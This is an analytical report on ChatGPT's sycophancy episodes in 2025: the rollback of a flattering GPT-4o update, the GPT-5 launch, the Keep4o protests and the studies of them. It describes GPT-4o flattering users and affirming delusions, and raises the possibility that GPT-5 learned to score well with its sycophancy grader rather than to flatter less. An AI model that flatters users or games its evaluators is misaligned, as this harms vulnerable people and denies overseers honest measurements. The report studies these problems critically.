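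The difference matters because GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after HH's release that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. Since March, he had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing secrets of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT during 2025, three of whom died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises the chatbot caused. But the first warnings came before HH existed, so withdrawing HH could not have solved the whole problem.

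OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It would treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. In its first post it had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. According to the article that Low reposted, OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. But the commercial pressure remained, and an internal memo of October 2025 set a target for increasing daily users.

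### Why users complained of flattery in April and of coldness in August

A little over three months after the rollback, many users demanded GPT-4o back because its replacement, GPT-5, seemed cold. The protests against flattery and coldness look contradictory if all users have the same taste.

The people who hated HH in public may have been largely different from those who had liked it in the A/B test. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April, so even a small minority could produce many complaints. Opinion was also divided later in the year. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum between July and December 2025. It estimates that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% was positive.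 Those who valued it often described trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, while many critics wanted a frank opinion on their work. The percentages are rough because they come from counting words in posts found by searching for terms such as "flattery". The collection also begins too late to include April's complaints.

The protests also concerned different versions of GPT-4o. Users rejected HH in April and, if the newspaper's account is right, got GG back. OpenAI's release notes list only one other change to GPT-4o between then and the release of GPT-5, an adjustment to how it generated images. The model that users campaigned for in August was therefore probably close to the one OpenAI had restored in April. In both protests, users wanted a sudden change of personality undone.

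This fits what De Freitas and colleagues found among Replika's users, who reacted badly when a familiar companion seemed to become someone else. It does not show that the August protesters wanted warmth without flattery, since Altman considered GG too sycophantic too. The notes may also be incomplete. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues remembered the April version as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, the reverse of OpenAI's account.

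Some people may have disliked HH's lavish praise but still valued milder encouragement. A mental health practitioner in the same study defended GPT-4o by saying that it recognised how much courage it had taken people to ask for help, rather than simply calling them wonderful. That is closer to warmth than to sycophancy, though a reader can't tell whether the courage was real.

The length of the relationship probably mattered too. The April complaints spread as screenshots of single replies, which strangers could judge, and HH was available too briefly for many people to become attached to it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in August users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o, a loss that a screenshot of one reply cannot show. Praise that looks absurd to a stranger may also seem natural to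 someone who has confided in the chatbot for months.

The difference between HH and GG is the best documented of these explanations, and it removes most of the apparent contradiction. It does not explain why some people grieved in August. Long relationships seem a better explanation for that. Nobody has published data that follow the same users through both protests, so the share who joined both is unknown.

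The April case also suggests that demand does not always push companies toward flattery. Public ridicule from some users led OpenAI to give up a version that brought users back more often. But the flattery they ridiculed was easy to see. GG attracted less ridicule and remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August.

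## The GPT-5 launch and the return of GPT-4o, August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model. About 24 hours later it promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and a week after that it made GPT-5 friendlier. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and some users missed the praise, but the protests were also about the many other things OpenAI had changed at the same time.

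### Nine days in August

GPT-5 was a set of models under one name. In ChatGPT, a fast model answered most questions, a slower "thinking" model answered harder ones, and a router chose between them. OpenAI wanted this system to replace the old menu of models, which Altman had called a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

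OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Willison pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no notice period. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Yet in its notes for the same day, OpenAI gave users of an older voice mode 30 days' warning. Programmers kept access to the old models through the API. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan also kept them.

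The router also broke on launch day. In a post that Willison quoted, Altman admitted that it was down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. Requests for GPT-4o dominated the session, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an "evocative image" and said OpenAI was working on something. Shortly before noon in California, he promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. He also promised to double Plus users' message limits for GPT-5, show more clearly which model was answering, and make the thinking model easier to select.

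GPT-4o returned on Saturday, according to *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small Heidelberg University study of online reactions. At first subscribers had to turn on a setting called "show legacy models", Ticong wrote in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025).

OpenAI went further on Tuesday 12 August, putting GPT-4o in the menu by default for all paying users and giving them a switch that added o3, GPT-4.1 and other models. Users could also choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5, and Plus subscribers could send the thinking model 3,000 messages a week. GPT-4.5 remained limited to Pro subscribers because it "costs a lot of GPUs", Altman wrote in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o again, and the company did withdraw it in February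 2026.

OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o for people on the free plan. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that this abandoned many vulnerable users. Free users did get the last concession of the period, a warmer tone for GPT-5, which OpenAI announced on Friday 15 August.

### How much less sycophantic GPT-5 was

After the April rollback, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to avoid sycophancy. Training has more effect than rewriting a system prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, the company took conversations typical of ChatGPT, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

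In the driving-test example, the flattering reply scored half a point higher than the honest one when user approval made up half of the reward. Deducting more than half a point for sycophancy would put the honest reply ahead, even though the user would still enjoy the honest reply less.

OpenAI then measured the result in two ways. It tested each model offline on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and were likely to draw out a bad response. It also randomly sampled live responses from early A/B trials, in which some ChatGPT users already had GPT-5, and estimated how common sycophancy was in GPT-5 compared with the latest GPT-4o.

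| | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast model | GPT-5, thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline sycophancy score** | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| **Live traffic, free users** | baseline | 69% lower | not reported |
| **Live traffic, paying users** | baseline | 75% lower | not reported |

The fast model took over GPT-4o's role. Its offline sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the reductions in live traffic, so the improvement was probably real and fairly large. Gizmodo reports that the share of sycophantic replies in the offline test fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

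It is harder to say how much of this an ordinary user would have noticed. The offline test used messages likely to provoke sycophancy, so the 14.5% is not the rate in everyday use. OpenAI published only the relative change for live traffic, and called it preliminary. A 75% reduction would be obvious if one reply in five had been flattering, but hardly noticeable if it had been one in 500.

GPT-5 may also have partly learned to get good scores from the grader rather than to flatter less. OpenAI used one sycophancy score in training and another in testing, and did not say whether the same grader produced both. If the same grader did, the tests would miss any flattery it had failed to recognise in training. OpenAI also had no benchmark yet for emotional dependency, which a model could encourage even if it stopped praising bad ideas. The company described such dependency as important but apparently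 rare, and therefore hard to measure.

With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable and also less friendly in tone. Gizmodo quotes the company describing GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. People who opened ChatGPT on 7 August could easily have mistaken the two changes for a single one.

### Several complaints at once

Many users found GPT-5 cold or terse. The Guardian's *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT’s old model* (2025) reports that they thought it less chatty and less fun. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces a Reddit post by a user whose "only friend" had been an older model, GPT-4.5. This person was used to getting a little paragraph with some optimism, and now got "literally one sentence" of corporate prose. The return of GPT-4o would not have brought back GPT-4.5, which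 OpenAI restored on 12 August only for people paying $200 a month.

Other users complained that GPT-5 gave worse answers. The router is supposed to choose a model based on how complex a request is, which tools it needs and whether the user has asked for careful thought. While it was broken, hard questions presumably went to the fast model. Willison noted that even a working router made ChatGPT less predictable, because the choice of model can change an answer dramatically. Goldman reported that some users suspected OpenAI of quietly sending them to cheaper models. William Falcon, who runs an AI company, told her that people were upset simply because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

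OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o. On typical ChatGPT prompts with web browsing turned on, its fast model gave 44% fewer answers containing a major factual error. Users who found GPT-5 both colder and less intelligent on launch day may still have been right on both counts. The coldness came from its training, while the apparent drop in intelligence came at least partly from a fault that OpenAI fixed the next day.

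Some people had built working routines around particular models. One former subscriber, also quoted by Daring Fireball, had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and asked what kind of company "deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight". This complaint was about planning and control, and it would have applied even if those three models had been colder. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* separates professional losses from personal ones, but the two could overlap. A commenter quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and felt that GPT-5 had damaged their ability to work.

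Some users felt the loss of GPT-4o deeply. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. In a forum for people with AI partners, another said they were scared to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating".

Most of these complaints had a remedy that involved no flattery at all:

| Complaint | Likely cause | Remedy without flattery |
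|---|---|---|
| **Colder tone** | Training | Friendlier wording |
| **Shorter answers** | Training, perhaps also the router | Longer answers |
| **Worse answers** | Router fault | Repair the router |
| **Broken workflows** | Removal without notice | Notice and a transition period |
| **Lost choice** | Removal of the menu | Restore the menu |
| **Loss of a companion** | Removal of a particular model | Continued access, or help with the transition |
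| **Less praise and agreement** | Training against sycophancy | None, unless the praise was deserved |

The return of GPT-4o helped with nearly every complaint in the table, so a user who asked for it could have had any of them. To test demand for flattery alone, OpenAI would have had to offer two versions of the same model that were equally warm, talkative and capable, and differed only in how readily they agreed with false or doubtful claims. It would also have had to assign these versions to users at random rather than listen to those who wrote on Reddit.

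Altman said the router was working again on Friday, but users went on asking for GPT-4o, so the router fault cannot have been the whole problem. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, one of which, "Listener", it described as "warm and laid-back". Nobody has published figures on how many protesters tried it, so its failure to calm them is only weak evidence that they wanted more than a warmer tone. But some users were attached to GPT-4o itself and would have rejected any replacement, however much it flattered them, because they regarded their companion and the model as the same thing. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", wrote one user in Lai's study of the protests, as The Decoder reports.

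### Why OpenAI gave way

No drop in overall usage forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Four days after the launch, Turley told Heath that usage and growth looked good. By the end of the week Altman was reporting record numbers of users every day, according to Futurism. The protest was too small or too recent to reduce the totals. These figures do not show that users preferred GPT-5's manner, however, because a famous company's biggest launch of the year attracts curious people whatever the product sounds like. Ticong found several commenters who said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but OpenAI has not said how many people did so.

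Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if its numbers were fine. Turley answered that a good product has to serve both the average user and the most demanding one, and that averages can hide what devoted customers feel. He thought companies that follow short-term metrics usually run their products "into the ground". He said the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". OpenAI had wanted to simplify ChatGPT and had underestimated how many enthusiasts were on its cheaper plans.

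As with the HH update in April, OpenAI changed course because of public complaints even though its own numbers looked good. This time, the complaints favoured the more flattering model. In Hirschman's terms, voice (complaining) mattered more than exit (leaving) both times. A company that responds this way will be sensitive to whichever users complain loudest, and people who feel they have lost a friend have a strong reason to complain.

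It may also misjudge what that group wants. In posts included in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), an OpenAI employee who goes by roon said he had received many private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and that many of them were "clearly written by 4o". If he was right, users had asked the model to write appeals for its own return. They may have been sincere, but the wording of those messages would reveal little about their reasons. Roon also said that the rarer kinds of interaction with GPT-4o scared him, and that he had not appreciated their scale until OpenAI tried to remove the model.

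### Altman on attachment and adult users

Turley told Heath he was surprised that people felt so strongly about one model rather than about ChatGPT as a whole. There had been warnings, including the Replika protests and a mock funeral in San Francisco on 2 August, five days before the launch. About 200 people attended the funeral, which was for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Platformer describes eulogies and an attempt at resurrection. People mourned even though Anthropic had given two months' notice before it shut off access.

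Altman explained his own thinking in a post on Sunday 10 August, which Kellogg reproduces, and stressed that it was not yet OpenAI's official position. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He said OpenAI had been following this for about a year, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

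Altman said that a chatbot should not reinforce the beliefs of users who are in a fragile state and prone to delusion, and he considered these cases extreme but fairly clear. The Wall Street Journal had just published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. Altman worried more about people who feel better after each conversation while the chatbot gradually leads them away from what is good for them in the long run, and about people who want to use it less but feel unable to.

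For everyone else, Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults", which in his view sometimes meant pushing back so that they got what they really wanted. Many people use ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach, and he thought this could be very good for them. Heavy use did not worry him if people got good advice, moved toward their own goals and became more satisfied with their lives over the years.

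Altman's standard is sensible but hard to apply to his decision to restore GPT-4o, because it depends on a chatbot's effects over years, and OpenAI brought the model back within days because of how people felt at the time. Respect for adult choice supports giving users the model they ask for, while pushing back supports giving them the more critical one. Altman hoped ChatGPT could help settle such questions by asking users how they were doing with their goals. This would work for some users, but the ones he worried about most are, by his own description, unaware that the chatbot is harming them, so they would presumably report that all was well.

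Altman came closest to describing a demand for flattery itself on Cleo Abram's podcast, as quoted by Windows Central. He thought it was great that ChatGPT had become "less of a yes man" but found it heartbreaking that some users asked for the old manner back. They told him that nobody had ever supported them and that no parent had ever told them they were doing a good job. Windows Central presents this as the reason users clung to older models after GPT-5, but Altman was talking about the effort to make ChatGPT more critical, not about GPT-4o's removal. He did not say how many users had told him this. It is also unclear whether they wanted flattery, since they may well have been doing a good job and an honest chatbot could have told them so.

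At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided bonds like those fans form with celebrities. Asked whether he had grieved for GPT-4o, he replied, "I had not an ounce of that." Barchart quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been aware of users who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT and was thinking about them.

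### A retreat on safety?

Several critics thought OpenAI had sacrificed safety for popularity. A thread by Newgas on the forum LessWrong compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that stopped supplying its addicts and then "caved" when they protested. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted by Tangermann in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, argued that people want self-destructive things and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to supply them. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* also described the return of GPT-4o as catering to people who relied heavily on ChatGPT.

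If Turley's account is accurate, the cigarette comparison is wrong about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic on purpose, but it removed GPT-4o to simplify the menu, so bringing it back did not reverse a safety decision. The critics have a stronger case about the effect. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Subscribers who switched back to it got a model with nearly three times GPT-5's score on OpenAI's own sycophancy test, and those most eager to switch probably included many of the people most vulnerable to these flaws.

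Turley denied that OpenAI had an incentive to keep people talking. He told Heath that ChatGPT is free and that people subscribe if they like it. When users call it their only and best friend, he regards this as a side effect that OpenAI should study, not something he wanted to build. A subscription business has less reason than an advertising business to maximise time in the app, but it still has strong reason to keep its subscribers. In August 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers were paying $20 a month specifically for GPT-4o.

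Removing GPT-4o abruptly carried risks, which count in favour of OpenAI's decision to bring it back. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reports, pointed out that people who already relied on the model for life advice could suffer from losing it without warning. In the Windows Central article on GPT-4o's return, a user with an eating disorder describes depression and relapses since OpenAI began changing its models, and asks what will happen to people who are "completely reliant" on them. This single account isn't enough to establish that the changes caused the relapses, but the Replika case had already given OpenAI reason to expect distress.

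This argument supports gradual withdrawal better than it supports permanent access. Platformer proposed at least several months' notice unless a model poses a catastrophic risk. John Gruber of Daring Fireball, who was much less sympathetic to the protesters, also thought paying customers could reasonably expect some warning, but not that old models would remain available forever.

Gruber said of the most attached users, "These people need help, and that help isn't going to come from a chatbot." Others rejected the idea that such reliance was unhealthy. In the reactions that Heidelberg University collected, one user argued that humans cannot truly share feelings, while AI has no prejudice and "no personal agenda". Another, on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, wrote that many people's emotional needs had become too intense for any living person to bear. A reply that received over 16,000 likes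 added that religion used to bear them.

The claim that AI has no agenda does not fit GPT-4o well, because OpenAI had trained it partly on what users approved of. Such a model may seem especially impartial to a person it agrees with. The point about unbearable needs is harder to dismiss. Someone who has exhausted the patience of friends and family gains little from being told to talk to them instead, and may reasonably prefer a flawed source of comfort to none.

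### "Good question"

Altman had already said he wanted GPT-5 to be warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (TechBriefly, 2025). On 15 August OpenAI changed the default personality because users had found it "too reserved and professional". The changes were meant to be subtle. GPT-5 would now say things like "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly acknowledge the user's circumstances where relevant.

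OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined in the announcement as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". This definition is narrower than the usual one because it covers the amount of praise and how it feels, but not whether the chatbot endorses something false. A cool, factual-sounding reply that confirmed the driving examiners' imaginary quota would therefore not count as sycophantic.

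The company's examples also come close to sycophancy. "Good question" is honest if the question is good, but it becomes meaningless if a chatbot says it to everyone, even though each user may enjoy hearing it. Only days earlier, Gruber had used "Great question!" to illustrate the sycophancy he disliked most in chatbots.

OpenAI said that the internal tests described in the system card showed no increase in sycophancy after the update compared with GPT-5's previous personality, but it gave no new scores. The result is plausible for such a small change, and it suggests that a company can make a model somewhat friendlier without making it agree more often. But OpenAI admitted that training models to be warm without being sycophantic was still an unsolved research problem.

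Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash against the update's friendlier tone, and Tangermann found users of one Reddit forum divided over what they wanted GPT-5 to be. A campaigner for GPT-4o dismissed the new phrases as "kindness as a label" and said they had none of the old model's depth or ability to read the room. Altman wrote on the day of the update that the "real solution" was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much further (post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases*).

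The 15 August model remained the default for seven weeks. OpenAI then compared it with a 3 October update, which it had developed with more than 170 mental health experts to better recognise and respond to distress. The update gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. So although the August model had passed OpenAI's tests for sycophancy, it had given people in distress roughly three to five times as many inadequate responses as the update did.

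## What studies of the Keep4o protests found

Keep4o, the campaign to keep GPT-4o, took its name from a hashtag on X. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of posts about the model, and campaigners have run their own survey. Posts about companionship and GPT-4o's manner far outnumber posts about work, and many people also objected to losing the choice of model. OpenAI's measurements suggest that strong attachment is rare among ChatGPT users as a whole. Nobody has yet separated the protesters who missed GPT-4o's warmth from those who missed its tendency to agree with them.

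### Whose posts the researchers counted

Lai collected English posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, ending the day before OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the same hashtag for eight months, until after GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English reactions from 8 and 9 August, using search terms such as "4o" instead of the hashtag. More than 90% of Naito's posts also came from X.

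| | Naito | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Posts** | 150 | 1,482 | 61,846 |
| **Accounts** | not reported | 381 | 6,270 |
| **Languages** | Japanese and English | English | 38 |
| **Who sorted the posts** | Naito and GPT-5 | two researchers | GPT-4o mini |

A few people wrote much of this material. In Lai's collection, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts and one account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Wu left out replies and reposts and still found almost ten posts per account. Percentages of posts therefore can't be read as percentages of protesters, let alone of ChatGPT users.

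The people posting were also trying to persuade OpenAI to change its decision. Of the 598 replies in Lai's collection, 231 were addressed to Altman. Lai warns that people writing for an audience may exaggerate or stylise their grief and outrage. The grief may still be real, but the posts record the reasons people chose to give in public, which may differ from their actual reasons.

### Companionship and work

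Lai and a second researcher read all 1,482 posts and marked each one for ten kinds of dependence on the model. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by treating GPT-4o as a friend. About 13% expressed reliance on the model as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6.3% expressed both. Nearly 59% fit none of the ten categories.

The 13% figure overstates how much of the protest was about work. Lai counted 192 posts as instrumental, but only 55 mentioned productivity or automation, while 143 were in a category called "personal relevance", which covers feeling more confident, validated and understood. Most of the "instrumental" posts were therefore about how GPT-4o made its users feel about themselves.

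The 27% may be too low for a similar reason. The largest category, with 489 posts, covers people who saw the model as more than a tool and expected it to understand them. Lai's relational total is 402 posts, so it must leave out at least 87 of these. If a broader definition of attachment included all 489, the share would be at least a third.

Some complaints about work were nonetheless serious. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their routines around them. Users who wanted help with work could also care about the model's manner. One wrote that "a lot of smart people are assholes" and didn't care whether GPT-5 was more intelligent.

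Wu sorted posts by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to analyse, 22,879 gave at least one reason, and each of these could be counted under up to two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| **Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship** | 36.7% |
| **Interaction style and quality of responses** | 30.6% |
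| **Users' rights and fair treatment** | 29.2% |
| **No equivalent alternative** | 28.2% |
| **Public value and social ethics** | 25.2% |
| **Personalised support and shared history** | 11.4% |

These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts. To check the sorting, Wu had five AI models and one person who had not helped write the rules sort 200 of the posts again. Wu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sorters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between the person and the majority of the models, kappa was 0.80 for the lack of an alternative, 0.62 for trust and relationships, and 0.52 for personalised support. This is moderate to good agreement, but several reasons in the table are only a few points apart, so a different sorter could easily change their order. Wu describes these results as preliminary and has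 not yet run the same checks on the other parts of the analysis.

In May 2026, campaigners published an earlier case file based on 61,846 posts from the same months, very probably the same collection (#Keep4o Community, 2026). A trusted relationship was again the leading reason, at 36%. But the case file has 4,951 such posts, compared with 8,403 in Wu, and the share for the failure of substitutes is 18%, compared with Wu's 28%. The sorting rules may have changed between the two versions. The leading reason stayed the same, which is some evidence that it is real, but the sizes of the other groups depend heavily on how they are defined.

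### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai suspected that users' disappointment became a campaign because OpenAI had taken away a choice. This explanation draws on what psychologists call reactance, in which people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom try to get it back.

To test this, Lai used software to search the posts for wording about a loss of choice and wording about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of those that did not. The ratio of these figures, called the risk ratio, is 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For the language of friendship and grief, the ratio was 1.44, with an interval of 0.91 to 2.28. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is compatible with no link.

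Lai also sorted the posts by how strongly they described the loss of choice:

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language |
|---|---|---|
| **None or only implied** | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| **Explicit** | 41 | 14.6% |
| **Coercive, such as "forced" or "imposed"** | 31 | 51.6% |

The jump to 51.6% is based on 16 of 31 posts. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, and the range would be wider if a few prolific accounts wrote several of them. The share also did not rise gradually, because posts that plainly stated that OpenAI had removed a choice used rights language no more often than the rest. Lai therefore calls the result suggestive.

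The search software also missed most of the posts that human readers judged to mention lost choice. It found at most about 16% of them and counted the rest as not mentioning it. Angry people also tend to use strong words of every kind, so someone who writes "forced" may be more likely to write "rights" in the same post, whatever made them angry.

Campaigners have drawn stronger conclusions from these numbers than Lai does. The movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) presents the study as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable", and states that users whose agency OpenAI violates are twice as likely to join the resistance. But every post in the collection already carried the campaign's hashtag. The ratio compares protesters who mentioned lost choice with protesters who did not, so it cannot show what made anyone join. The press release also credits Lai with establishing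 a "neurological" form of bereavement, although Lai studied posts and took no neurological measurements.

Wu's larger collection of posts gives better evidence that users cared about choice itself. About a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason, a higher share than for any other main reason. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, slightly more than the 42% in which they wanted access to GPT-4o. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only about 1%. These figures also cover disputes in the months after August, when users had new reasons to distrust OpenAI, so the August protesters may have cared less about accountability than the figures suggest.

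### Japanese and English reactions

Naito found attachment in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and in 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). A post counted if it described the model as a partner, friend or similar figure, or expressed hurt at losing a particular personality. One Japanese user had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart". English speakers more often joked, insulted someone or criticised the company.

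The difference is large, but part of it may come from the method. Naito placed ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. The second sorter was GPT-5, the model people were complaining about, and it disagreed with Naito on 27 of the 150 posts. Even if all 27 were Japanese posts that Naito wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would still be 42%, slightly higher than the English share, so the disputed posts alone cannot explain the whole gap. But agreement was probably weaker than Naito reports. The kappa of 0.82 is the same as the plain rate of agreement, 123 posts out of 150, and correcting for chance agreement would lower it to about 0.7.

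Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships and therefore describe the change as losing a relationship. This is possible, but Naito did not test it. The language of a post does not establish which country its writer is from, and people who post about ChatGPT on X in Japanese within two days of a launch may differ from those who post in English in age, habits or how they use the product. With 150 posts, Naito could not adjust for any of this.

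Naito also argues that attachment is a safety problem, because a company will find it hard to correct a model's faults once many people are attached to it. Naito recommends that companies measure attachment early and let the old and new versions run side by side for a while. Two days of posts cannot show whether the argument is true in general, but it fits the return of GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself had found more sycophantic than its successor.

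### Whether anything could replace GPT-4o

Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to a competitor or reaching the model through the API. Yet 28% of the posts that gave a reason argued that nothing else was equivalent. Wu concludes that users doubted whether GPT-4o could be replaced and were not yet asking how to manage the move. A simpler explanation for part of the shortage of posts about alternatives is that people who are happy with a new chatbot have little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about the old one.

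The campaign's own survey has the same difficulty. In December 2025, *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) gathered 645 valid responses from people reached through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Duchesne and Xu wrote their report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Both belong to the movement and use GPT-4o as an aid themselves, and they declare this conflict of interest. Their survey is best read as evidence of what committed users say about themselves.

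Most of these users reported a disability, an illness or a mental health condition. Of those who did and still used GPT-4o, 90% had looked for another model that met their needs, and 95% of those who had looked found none adequate. But people who had found a good replacement had probably already stopped using GPT-4o. Among respondents who had left, 34% of the 47 who had used it mainly as an accessibility aid had found a suitable alternative, as had 49% of the 78 others. These groups are small, but their results suggest that GPT-4o was easier to replace than the 95% figure implies.

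Duchesne and Xu's boldest claim is about well-being. They asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how their lives were before GPT-4o, while they had stable access to it, and afterwards. Respondents with a condition remembered an improvement of about four points, and those without one about three. Among people with conditions, how much they relied on the model accounted for 8.4% of the differences in improvement. Duchesne and Xu compare this figure favourably with the effect of antidepressants.

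The comparison with antidepressants doesn't hold. Researchers measure an antidepressant's effect by randomly giving some patients the drug and others a placebo. Duchesne and Xu measured whether people who called GPT-4o essential also remembered greater benefits from it, and those two answers would tend to go together even if the model had done nothing. The respondents also had reason to answer emphatically, since they knew the survey would support advocacy and feared losing access. Many may well have benefited, but this method cannot establish by how much.

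### The campaigners' answer to the charge of flattery

In the February press release, the #keep4o movement rejects the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering". It argues that the model works as a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people in particular to organize their thoughts and deal with a world not designed for them. The movement says that critics who call the bond an addiction or a delusion are insulting people for using an aid.

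Parts of the survey support this. Among 78 autistic respondents, 87% valued being able to communicate naturally without "translating" themselves, and 54% mentioned predictable patterns of interaction. Predictability is different from warmth and sycophancy, and a sudden change of model would take it away even from someone who never wanted praise. The question about the "cognitive bridge" had a 90% positive result but is less useful because, as Duchesne and Xu concede, it offered only strongly positive options and nothing for people who found the model moderately helpful.

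The press release also reports that 47% of surveyed users have a licensed therapist who regards GPT-4o as a positive aid. That is about 35 of the 75 people in a follow-up survey, and they were describing what their therapists think. A collection of more than 1,000 testimonials also relies on users' own accounts. In one, a person with irritable bowel syndrome reports that five years of symptoms disappeared after two weeks with GPT-4o. The relief may be real, but a testimonial cannot show that a chatbot caused it.

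None of this shows that GPT-4o didn't flatter its users, since a model can help a person organise their day and also tell them that a bad plan is brilliant. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o was considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5, and the survey figures the campaigners cite don't measure how often GPT-4o agreed with respondents who were wrong.

The campaigners have a stronger argument about OpenAI's part in the attachment. When the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated an affectionate, talkative assistant, and Altman posted the word "her", apparently a reference to the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI. The movement objects that OpenAI sold people a relationship and later treated their attachment as a sign that something was wrong with them. The launch weakens any attempt to blame the attachment on users alone, though it isn't evidence about whether the model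 was sycophantic.

### How common attachment is among all users

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024. It did so with the MIT Media Lab, and one researcher compared the work to "going into the darkness".

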